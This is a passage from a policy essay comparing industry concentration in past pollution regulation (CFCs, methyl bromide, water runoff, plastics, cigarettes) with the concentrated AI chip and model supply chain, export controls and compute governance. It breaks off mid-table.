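The treaty's design also helped make the problem manageable. DeSombre points out that a two-thirds majority of members can tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice, and no legislature has to ratify it. Governments could therefore agree to a 50% cut in CFCs in 1987 and move to a full phaseout as the science became clearer.

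How wicked a problem is also depends partly on how broadly people define it, and climate change can look tamer when it is divided into parts. Grundmann suggests treating cement, steel and electricity as separate problems, each with its own measure of progress. Governments have already dealt with HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, separately by adding them to the ozone treaty.

A clear solution does not guarantee quick action either. Taking lead out of petrol was about as straightforward as a pollution problem can be, and it still took more than half a century.

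### Methyl bromide: the same treaty, but a different result

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. It also destroys ozone, and the countries in the Montreal Protocol added it to the treaty in 1992. As with CFCs, a few companies made most of it. Gareau lists five, including Ethyl, which once had a monopoly on lead additives, and Atochem, one of the five large CFC producers.

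Its use was small and specialised. The United States used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, almost 40% of the world total, and roughly half of that was used on Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. Cutting emissions would still have had a large benefit. Under some conditions, each 10% cut would have helped the ozone layer as much as bringing the CFC phaseout forward by three years.

The treaty's members agreed in 1997 that industrial countries would stop using methyl bromide in 2005, with some exemptions. These were much easier to get than exemptions for CFCs. A CFC use had to be critical for "health, safety or the functioning of society", whereas a government seeking an exemption for methyl bromide could argue that farmers had no feasible alternative and that losing the chemical would cause "significant market disruption".

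The treaty's expert committee reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95% of uses. But during the negotiations in 2003, an American delegate warned that refusing exemptions could break up the domestic coalition behind the treaty, and in 2005 American strawberry and tomato growers received exemptions for almost 10,000 tonnes. In 2007 the United States had exemptions for more than 5,000 tonnes, compared with about 700 for the European Union, and by 2009 it accounted for over 90% of all exemptions. The last exemption for California's strawberry fields ended in 2016.

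Gareau attributes much of the delay over methyl bromide to its makers, who had no substitute to sell. The CFC producers who joined the treaty's technical committees had a commercial reason to find replacements. The methyl bromide makers on the equivalent committee planned no alternatives and fought to have it conclude that none existed.

The growers mattered too. They feared losing sales to China, which was growing far more strawberries with little methyl bromide. The California Strawberry Commission helped pay for the economic research behind the American requests. Growers fund the commission through a compulsory levy, so they had already overcome the free-rider problem that Olson describes. But another economist found that growers would ultimately bear only a fraction of the cost the government claimed.

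Methyl bromide counts against several of the explanations. It had few makers, a small place in the economy and a clear solution, and some economists found that a phaseout would benefit society as a whole. It fits better with the idea that producers accept regulation when they can profit from the replacement. But CFCs and methyl bromide also differed in their users, their exemption rules and the politics of the time, as some members of Congress were attacking ozone science in the mid-1990s. The treaty still partly succeeded with methyl bromide, since American exemptions for 2007 came to only about a fifth of what the country had used in 1991.

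### Pipes and fields under the Clean Water Act

The American Clean Water Act of 1972 requires a permit for any factory or sewage works that discharges through a pipe or ditch, and the permit limits what it may release. But farmers need no permit for rain that washes fertiliser and manure off their fields. In 1977 Congress exempted water returning from irrigated fields, and in 1987 it exempted farm stormwater. The federal government mostly gives the states money to encourage farmers to take voluntary measures, such as planting strips of grass beside streams.

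In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed state officials about long-established plans to clean up polluted waters. They reported that 83% of the plans had met their targets for pipes and other permitted sources, but only 20% had met those for runoff. These were the officials' own assessments, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

Other measurements support this. The economists David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro analysed 50 million readings from 240,000 sites and found that the share of American waters unfit for fishing fell by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. But nutrients from farms in the Mississippi basin still leave part of the Gulf of Mexico with too little oxygen for most sea life. That area covered about 4,400 square miles in the summer of 2025, more than twice the official target.

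Pipes were easier to regulate mainly because an inspector can take a sample at the end of one, not because there were few of them. The country has about 16,000 public sewage works and many more industrial dischargers. The federal government also helped cities by paying up to three quarters of the cost of new treatment plants in the programme's early years.

A handful of companies make most of the nitrogen fertiliser used in the United States, but regulating them would be a crude way to reduce farm runoff. How much fertiliser reaches a river depends on the soil, the weather and when the farmer spreads it, just as a power plant's sulphur emissions depend on whether it has a scrubber.

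Since the 1990s, Florida has required growers in the farmland south of Lake Okeechobee to hold permits and take measures against phosphorus runoff. It checks the results by sampling the water that leaves the whole area. The state aimed to reduce phosphorus by 25%, and the reduction has averaged more than 50%. Two large sugar companies dominate this farmland, so the success could be due to either the small number of growers or the unusual drainage system, in which canals and pumps make runoff easy to measure.

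### Plastics: how concentrated are the producers?

Governments began work on a treaty against plastic pollution in 2022 and gave themselves two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026), but they missed the deadline. The talks first failed to finish in South Korea (PINA's *Plastic pollution treaty negotiations adjourn in Busan, to resume next year*, 2024). The next round, in Geneva, also ended without a deal (PINA's *Historic missed opportunity, plastic treaty talks end in Geneva with no deal*, 2025).

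The main dispute in the plastics treaty talks is over limits on production. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that about 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth in plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit. Plastics are made mostly from oil and gas. In late 2026 the chair of the talks, Julio Cordano, circulated a paper with optional wording that would leave production out of the treaty. Environmental groups objected that this favoured the industry, and Cordano replied that everybody had to be able to accept the result. Negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

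The plastics industry is much closer in concentration to fossil fuels than to CFCs, though people sometimes cite it as an industry with few producers that has still escaped limits. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, estimated that 20 companies made the raw material for 55% of the world's single-use plastic waste in 2019, and that the largest, ExxonMobil, made about 4.5%. Those shares imply an HHI between about 150 and 450, equivalent to between 22 and 66 firms of equal size. The stalled plastics talks are therefore only weak evidence about what happens when there are few producers.

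Plastics makers are also unlikely to profit from a limit, because it would help companies that sell glass, paper or refillable containers, and few of the big plastics producers sell these. The national interests of oil exporters matter as much as those of the companies, because the talks have relied on consensus, which lets a small group of countries block an agreement.

Four years without a treaty is not unusually slow. International talks on ozone began in the early 1980s and were deadlocked through 1984, and the agreement countries signed in 1985 set no binding limits.

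### The cigarette makers in one room

Cigarettes are a consumer product rather than an industrial pollutant, but few industries have been as concentrated as cigarette manufacturing. In the early 1950s six companies made nearly all the cigarettes sold in the United States.

Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer. In December 1953 the heads of most of the big tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they placed a joint advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to fund research into whether smoking was harmful. The companies spent decades telling the public that the question was still open. Winsemius thought a minister could solve the ozone problem by getting 38 companies into one room, but the tobacco companies met to protect their product.

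Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets from 1966, and the same law stopped states from requiring a stronger one. Congress then banned broadcast advertising of cigarettes from 1971. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2000 that the FDA had no authority to do so. Congress gave it that authority in 2009.

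Philip Morris, which by then sold about half of all American cigarettes, supported the 2009 law. Its main competitors opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising make it harder for other brands to catch up with the leader. Du Pont had also backed rules that suited it better than they suited its competitors. In both industries, one company was large enough that its change of position mattered, but it changed position only when the rule seemed likely to help it or had become hard to avoid.

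The small number of tobacco companies did make it easier to collect money from them. In 1998 the four largest agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. The states could hardly have negotiated such a deal with thousands of small manufacturers.

The cigarette makers had advantages besides their small number. Their customers were addicted, tobacco was an important crop in several states, and governments depended on cigarette taxes. Nobody can therefore say how much sooner Congress would have acted against a less concentrated industry.

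### Nine cases side by side

The table codes each case by the same rules, mostly for the United States. Plastics are coded for the world.

- **Few makers:** ten or fewer firms made more than half of the product, or of the main input behind the pollutant.
- **Few users:** fewer than 1,000 firms or people used the product or released the pollutant.
- **Substitute ready:** when the limit took effect, or today if there is none, most users could switch to something already available that did the job about as well.
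- **Makers could sell it:** the existing makers could expect to earn much of the money from the substitute.
- **Visible cost:** the rule would raise a price that most households pay every month by more than 5%.
- **Years to a rule:** the time from a prominent scientific or official warning until a binding limit on most of the product or pollution took effect.

| Case | Few makers | Few users | Substitute ready | Makers could sell it | Visible cost | Years to a rule |
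|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 15 (1974–1989) |
| Lead in petrol | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 55 (1924–1979) |
| Sulphur dioxide | No | Yes | Yes | Some | No | 23 (1972–1995) |
| Carbon dioxide | No | No | Partly | Few | Yes | None after 47 (since 1979) |
| Methyl bromide | Yes | Probably not | Partly | No | No | 3 (1992–1995) |
| Factory and sewage pipes | No | No | Yes | No | Unclear | No clear first warning |
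| Farm runoff | Yes | No | Partly | No | Probably not | None after 54 (since 1972) |
| Plastics | No | No | Partly | No | Unclear | None after 54 (since 1972) |
| Cigarettes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | 59 (1950–2009) |

The warning for acid rain is an influential paper that American scientists published in 1972. For plastic, it is a report from the same year of particles floating in the Sargasso Sea. For carbon dioxide, it is a 1979 report from the National Academy of Sciences. For runoff, it is the Clean Water Act itself, which required states to plan for pollution from farms. The three years for methyl bromide run only to its first limit, a freeze, so they leave out the long fight over exemptions.

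Having few makers did not reliably lead to quick action. Among the five cases with few makers, the wait ranged from 3 to 59 years, and farm runoff still has no general limit. The two cases with the shortest waits, methyl bromide and CFCs, both had few makers. But they also share a treaty, and methyl bromide was regulated quickly partly because CFCs had been regulated first.

The results depend heavily on the choice of dates. The wait for lead was 55 years if the warning came with the factory deaths of 1924, but 14 if it came with Clair Patterson's work in 1965. The wait for cigarettes would fall from 59 years to 16 if a packet warning counted as a limit, though it isn't one. With the shorter waits, CFCs, lead and cigarettes would all have taken about 15 years. Both ways of counting are defensible, so the order of the cases should not carry much weight.

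### How much can so few cases prove?

A single clear exception refutes a claim that something always happens, however many cases fit it. Lead and cigarettes show that having few makers does not guarantee early regulation. Factory pipes show that a government can impose and enforce limits on thousands of sources.

Measuring how much each condition matters is much harder. Five conditions, each present or absent, make 32 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine. In the table, only sulphur dioxide clearly has few users, only CFCs clearly have makers that could profit from the substitute, and only carbon dioxide clearly has a visible cost. Anything else unusual about one of those cases could explain its outcome just as well.

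More cases would be of limited help in working out which condition mattered, because the conditions tend to occur together. A specialised chemical often has few makers because patents or difficult chemistry keep others out. It also tends to have a small market and a narrow use that another chemical might serve, so replacing it costs the country little. A fuel that powers a whole economy has a market large enough for many producers. It also has many uses, no single substitute and a cost that every household notices.

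Counting only producers can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose governments act early on a pollutant whenever a cheap substitute exists, and never otherwise. Out of 20 pollutants, ten have few producers, and eight of those have cheap substitutes. The other ten have many producers, and only two of those have cheap substitutes. Governments will act early on eight of the pollutants with few producers and two of those with many. Anyone who counted only producers would conclude that having few of them makes early action four times as likely, although the number of producers has no effect in this example. They could detect the mistake only by looking at the two pollutants with few producers and no cheap substitute, or the two with many producers and a cheap substitute.

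Du Pont reversed its position on CFCs even though the number of producers had hardly changed, so something else must have prompted the reversal.

The choice of cases can also mislead. People remember the great successes and the long failures, and methyl bromide appears here because it is an exception. Some pollutants with few makers attracted much less attention. One example is PCBs, toxic chemicals used in electrical equipment, whose only American maker was Monsanto. A Swedish chemist reported in 1966 that they were building up in wildlife, Monsanto stopped making them in 1977, and a federal ban on their manufacture took effect in 1979. A fair test would start from a list of every pollutant that governments considered regulating, including those few people remember.

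## How concentrated is the supply of advanced AI, and will it stay so?

One American company, Nvidia, sells about 86% of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. By comparison, Du Pont had less than half of the American market for lead additives in 1974 and for CFCs in 1986. These chips provide *compute*, the computing power that AI needs, and several steps in making them each depend on one to three companies. A government that could control those companies' sales would seem to have the advantage EPA had over the CFC makers. But a trained AI model is a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it without going back to its producer.

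### From a lithography machine to a chatbot

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration along the whole supply chain. From upstream to downstream, the main steps are:

- **Lithography:** a machine prints the pattern of the circuits onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines.
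- **Chip making:** a factory builds up the chip layer by layer. Taiwan accounts for 92% of the most advanced production, nearly all of it at one company, TSMC.
- **Memory:** high-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and supplies it with data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it.
- **Packaging:** TSMC also does about 90% of the work of joining processors and memory into a single unit.
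- **Accelerators:** these are the finished AI chips. Nvidia designs and sells most of them but has no chip factories of its own.
- **Cloud:** companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install accelerators by the thousand in data centres and rent them out.
- **Models:** a developer uses the accelerators to train a model, then sells access to it or publishes it.

| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
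|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 100% (one firm) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (one firm) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of AI models | 19% (one firm) | About 1,150 | 8.7 |

The American CFC market had an HHI of 2,958 in 1986, which falls between the figures for memory and design software. Akimitsu gives no HHI for accelerators, but Nvidia's share alone would contribute about 7,400. Google and Amazon also design accelerators for their own data centres, and TSMC makes those as well as Nvidia's. A rule that applied only to Nvidia would therefore miss a good deal of compute that a rule on TSMC would cover.

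A *chokepoint* is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and buyers cannot avoid. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares AI with nuclear technology. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

An upstream supplier's power comes mostly from being able to refuse a sale. If a metal makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling the metal's price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.1%, but a factory that cannot get the metal cannot make the chip. Akimitsu's main example is gallium, of which China produces about 99%. China began requiring export licences for it in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. Refiners recover gallium from common aluminium ores,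 so other countries could build their own refineries.

The chokepoints in the AI supply chain fall under several governments. The EPA had legal authority over every CFC factory in the United States, but the US government needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to control the supply of AI chips.

### How many companies can train a frontier model?

The HHI for models measures how much customers use each company's models, not how many companies could train a leading one. A company with a cheap, mediocre model may have many users. The data come from a single service, OpenRouter, which passes software developers' requests to many models, so they exclude people who go directly to a company's own chatbot.

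A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Belfield thought international rules could focus on 5 to 10 companies, and that range still looks about right in late 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI clearly qualify. Meta, xAI and a few Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, qualify if we include companies that are some months behind.

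Broader definitions give a much larger number of developers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) began its survey with 36 major model providers, but its list includes Midjourney, known for generating images, and several small companies. Akimitsu also reports an HHI of about 490 for developers in 2025, equivalent to about 20 firms of equal size. That index counts the models each organisation released, so a modest model counts as much as the best one.

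Developers are much more concentrated by country. Of the 164 models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. The Chinese and American governments therefore have authority over the developers of about 90% of these models.

### Why is compute easier to control than data or ideas?

Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a group that included several OpenAI employees, argue that governments can control compute more easily than any of the others. They give four reasons:

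- **It is detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, draws more than 25 megawatts before counting the power for cooling. The largest data centres cover several football fields.
- **It is excludable.** Whoever has a chip can stop other people from using it. Once somebody publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict a method of encryption called RSA.
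- **It is quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one works. They have no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team.
- **It comes from few suppliers.** This makes it easier to find out where new chips go and to withhold them.

A government could use these properties to keep a register of chips, require companies to report large training runs, or cut off the supply to a company that broke the rules. Similarly, the EPA kept accounts for CFC makers and importers instead of inspecting refrigerators.

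Finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing, and a determined government could hide one underground. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings.

Controlling production suited CFCs because the harm depended mainly on how much was made. The same AI chip can help discover a medicine or plan a cyberattack, so a cap on production would restrict useful work along with dangerous work. Chips are more like coal, whose harm also depends on how it is used, since it causes much less acid rain if the power plant has a scrubber.

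Chips also keep working for years. Owners of leaky air conditioners had to keep buying CFCs to refill them, but a company that already has 100,000 accelerators can still train new models after chip sales stop. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that governments would find it considerably easier to track new chips than those already sold.

Monitoring computer use raises problems that CFC records did not. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, warn that it could expose private information and trade secrets. Other countries may also see monitoring as a way to protect American companies. France's AI Commission said that a 2023 US order on AI would reinforce US dominance by slowing development elsewhere.

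### What have export controls achieved?

The United States has used the chokepoint mainly to decide which countries get advanced chips, whereas the Montreal Protocol reduced the world's total supply of CFCs. American controls restrict how many of the best AI chips China gets, but they don't limit how many AI chips factories make in total.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, which stayed within the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly than the H100. The department tightened the rules a year later, but Chinese companies had already bought many H800s. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 of them to train the model behind its success in early 2025.

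A chokepoint also restricts supply only as long as the government that controls it wants it to, and American policy has changed direction several times. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

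Smuggling has weakened the controls too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that the company had complied with the law (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

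Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines the questions the hearing left unanswered. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That would be enough to train a frontier model if one company had them all, but smuggled chips probably end up with many buyers.

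The profits from smuggling AI chips resemble those from smuggling CFCs in the 1990s, but chips are worth far more for their size. A single chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a CFC smuggler needed many heavy cylinders of refrigerant to make as much money as one box of chips could bring.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Instead of smuggling chips, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia accelerators in data centres in Malaysia or elsewhere and use them over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, said it was bringing the rules on remote access into line with those on shipping chips.

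As Morrison Foerster explains, a company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and customers from other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provided this much compute have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now generally need a licence too, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

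"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as a single site, which makes it harder for a customer to stay below the limit by spreading work across several buildings.

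The rule moves part of the duty downstream, from the sale of a chip to the services a data centre provides. This reflects customers' shift from buying chips to renting them, but it also gives regulators more to watch. TSMC has few factories and cannot move them quickly, while a data centre can change customers in a day. The rule covers such changes even long after the original sale.

Early reports suggest that the restrictions are slowing Chinese developers. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), people familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas compute. Another developer, Z.AI, had already missed the planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model, and a source said the rule could delay it into 2027. Both forecasts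 came from unnamed people a week after the rule began, and other problems had already held up Z.AI's model. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. Even if that proves right, the controls would have set Chinese developers back by months rather than years.

### Can China make its own chips?

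ASML has never been able to sell EUV machines to China because the Dutch government has not allowed it. Chinese factories instead use older machines to print each layer in several passes, which costs more and produces more defective chips. Huawei and other companies sell accelerators made this way, and Chinese developers use them for part of their work.

Experts disagree about how far behind China is in chip making. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews one assessment that puts China generations behind in lithography and another that describes some Chinese chips as approaching recent Western designs. Both can be right, because a factory may be able to make a few thousand good chips but not millions cheaply. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet used it to make a working chip.

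Export controls may help China catch up. Ansari cites a mathematical model in which very strict controls backfire by encouraging the rival country to develop its own technology, while very lax ones are easy to evade. Restrictions on CFCs also created a market for substitutes, which helped the Montreal Protocol succeed because the substitutes did less damage. But a Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips would do the same job as the original, and American controls would not cover it.

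### Thousands of chips to train a model, a few to run it

*Training* means creating a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. *Inference* means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of a few can run a copy.

The weights of the largest published models take up about one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the model. A company with millions of customers needs far more chips because it runs many copies at once, and Sastry and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that inference makes up 80% to 90% of AI computing. But a criminal group that wants only one copy can run it on a small room of equipment.

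This is why many proposals focus on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict version, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban very large training runs and require any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to be in a monitored data centre. Even under that limit, someone could legally keep enough unmonitored chips to run one of today's largest published models.

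Sastry and colleagues think rules on how people use AI will also be necessary but cannot prevent the worst harms by themselves. A regulator would struggle to find every copy of a model, especially a stolen one. Training a model resembles making CFCs, and inference resembles using them, in that a few producers supply many users. But CFC users depended on the factories for every new kilogram, so closing the factories eventually stopped the use, whereas stopping new training runs would leave every existing model in use.

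### What would five years of better algorithms do?

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. At the slowest of these rates, the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, it has fallen by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, to about 4 × 10²³.

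The table converts this into a number of H100 chips, assuming that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, and that training takes 90 days. The last column shows the largest training run if developers keep doubling their compute every six months, as Akimitsu reports they have done on average since modern AI methods took off.

| Years from now | Operations to match today's model | H100s needed for 90 days | Operations in the largest training run |
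|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 4 × 10²³ | 130 | 10²⁹ |

In this example, a project that needs one of the world's largest data centres today would need 130 chips in five years. Between three and four years from now, it would fit under the 760-chip limit in the American rule on remote access. By the fifth year, it would also use far fewer than 10²⁴ operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so the project could need even fewer of them.

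The fastest estimate, a factor of 60 a year, cannot hold for long. At that rate, the compute requirement would fall to about 10¹⁷ operations after five years, which a laptop could do in a day or two. Researchers also measure progress in different ways, and some improvements work only for very large models. A factor of 3 a year is therefore the safer assumption, but even that would make any fixed limit on compute outdated within a few years.

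With CFCs, EPA did not have to keep lowering its limits just to provide the same protection, because a kilogram destroyed as much ozone in 1995 as it had in 1985.

The table also shows why the number of frontier developers could stay small. The leading companies benefit from better algorithms too, and they add more compute every year. If these trends continue for five years, a small company could match today's best model, but the best model by then would have used about 250,000 times as much compute as the small company's.

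Whether this is reassuring depends on the danger. A government worried about a single company or country gaining a decisive advantage would care most about who has the strongest model. But the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon depends on how many people can get one that is good enough, and that number would keep growing.

### Open weights, distillation and scattered data centres

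Most people who get access to a capable model will not have trained it. A developer that publishes a model's *open weights* lets anyone download and run it, and cannot take it back. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to Scher and colleagues, but anyone who downloads it can run it without repeating that training.

Open-weight models are already popular. Chinese ones drew about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, compared with 33% for American developers. Their share of all AI use is probably lower, because OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to whichever model is cheapest. The American rule of November 2026 still allows access to AI through open-weight models. It also removed a category from the unenforced 2025 system that would have let the government control exports of some model weights.

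*Distillation* means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. It can save a great deal of compute, because the new model builds on the work already done to train the other. Ansari points out that this can undermine rules based on training compute, since a small distilled model may be nearly as capable as a much larger one.

However, developers can make distillation of their models harder by refusing the queries it relies on. One person told The Business Times that American developers' safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay to GLM-5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore chokepoints for companies that rely on copying their models. Distillation helps these companies keep up with the leader but cannot take them past it.

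*Distributed training* connects chips in several places to train one model. Training normally requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, which is why developers put them in the same building. Newer methods need much less communication. Ansari reports that small companies have already trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models were much smaller than frontier ones, and researchers do not know whether the method can work at the scale of the largest training runs. If it can, large data centres will be less useful as a sign of who is training what.

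### Will the concentration last?

The case that concentration will last is strongest for chip making. ASML needed decades and billions of dollars to develop EUV lithography, and Barnett knows of no new method likely to replace today's giant chip factories soon. A country that wanted to copy the whole supply chain would also have to master memory, packaging and design software. The number of American companies making lead additives rose from one to four between 1948 and 1964, but the chemistry involved was far simpler than chip making.

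Rising costs could also keep the number of frontier developers small. Belfield estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment, which almost no company could afford. Electricity may be another obstacle for newcomers, since Akimitsu reports that a typical new American power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid.

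Belfield's argument depends on compute continuing to matter as much as it does now. He says the case would be much weaker if larger models stopped being reliably better, or if there were big advances in algorithms or distributed training. Z.AI claims that its newest model, with 750 billion weights, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Developers often exaggerate such results, but a company short of chips has a strong reason to look for ways to use less compute.

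The case that concentration will fade is strongest downstream. The number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, according to Barnett, though most chips are still in large American data centres. China has the money and the motive to build its own supply chain. Capable open-weight models are already on thousands of computers, and regulators cannot recall them later.

Barnett wants governments to keep the supply concentrated. He recommends limiting the spread of chip-making equipment and renting compute to small customers through the cloud instead of selling them chips. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and wants governments to be able to stop its development. Someone less worried about that danger might prefer a more competitive chip industry with lower prices.

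The two cases are about different parts of the supply chain, so both may be right. A few companies will probably still make the most advanced chips in 2030, and a few developers will probably still train the strongest models. Meanwhile, many more people will be able to run or train models as capable as the best ones of 2026.

A government that wanted to use the chokepoint would also need time to prepare. Most existing rules rely on companies to report their own use of compute, and Ansari finds that the tools for independently checking these reports are among the least developed. Chips that securely record how much computing they do would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. In those five and a half to eight years, algorithmic progress would cut the compute needed to match today's models by a factor of 400 to 6,500, even at the slowest estimated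 rate.

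## Does having few AI companies make regulation easier or harder to pass?

On 3 December 2026 officials from President Trump's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors within four weeks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The US government can therefore meet most of the leading American AI companies at once. But no federal law sets safety rules for them, although members of Congress have proposed such laws since 2023.

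### Is AI more like ozone or climate change?

In September 2024 Tom Dlal wrote a post marking the anniversary of the Montreal Protocol on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. One commenter called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was concentrated, there were few plants and substitutes were easy, and thought the treaty was a misleading precedent for AI and climate change. Another pointed out that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of leading developers in one country, and that a government could fairly easily pause most of them for a while, though this commenter was not recommending a pause.

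The first reply understates how hard it was to regulate CFCs, since their makers had long resisted and few substitutes were ready in 1987. The second reply supports only the administrative claim, because a government may be able to pause a few companies without wanting to. It also leaves out the Chinese developers, which are now only some months behind.

*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, suggests that AI might be the more tractable problem because it has a few leading developers and perhaps one or two dozen states that matter, while climate change has billions of emitters. But the essay argues that restraint is harder to defend for AI, because people hope AI will cure cancer and nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would. This contrast somewhat understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which heated homes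 and moved food for generations. A stronger argument is that other energy sources can provide heat and transport, whereas slowing AI might mean giving up cures that nobody has found yet.

An article in the magazine Resources (2026) argues that climate change is the closer match for AI, which it calls "climate change on steroids". Both risks are global and could be irreversible, and even a small chance of catastrophe may justify strong precautions. The main difference is timing, since some experts expect the worst dangers from AI within years rather than decades. The article also warns that AI policy could stall like carbon pricing, which economists have recommended for decades but Congress has never adopted.

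The forum commenter compared the number of producers, while the Resources article compared the kind of harm and the companies' incentives. The article argues that without federal rules no AI company has a reason to slow down. In Olson's terms, caution is a collective good for the industry. A developer that delays a model to test it is the only one that loses customers, while everyone shares the added safety. Having few developers makes it easier for them to agree, but a law could bind all of them at once, which is also what Du Pont wanted from the ozone treaty.

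### Which of Wilson's types does AI belong to?

AI regulation can fit any of Wilson's types, depending on what a rule requires.

| Policy | Who pays | Who benefits | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests, audits and incident reports | A few developers | Everyone who might suffer from an accident or misuse | Entrepreneurial |
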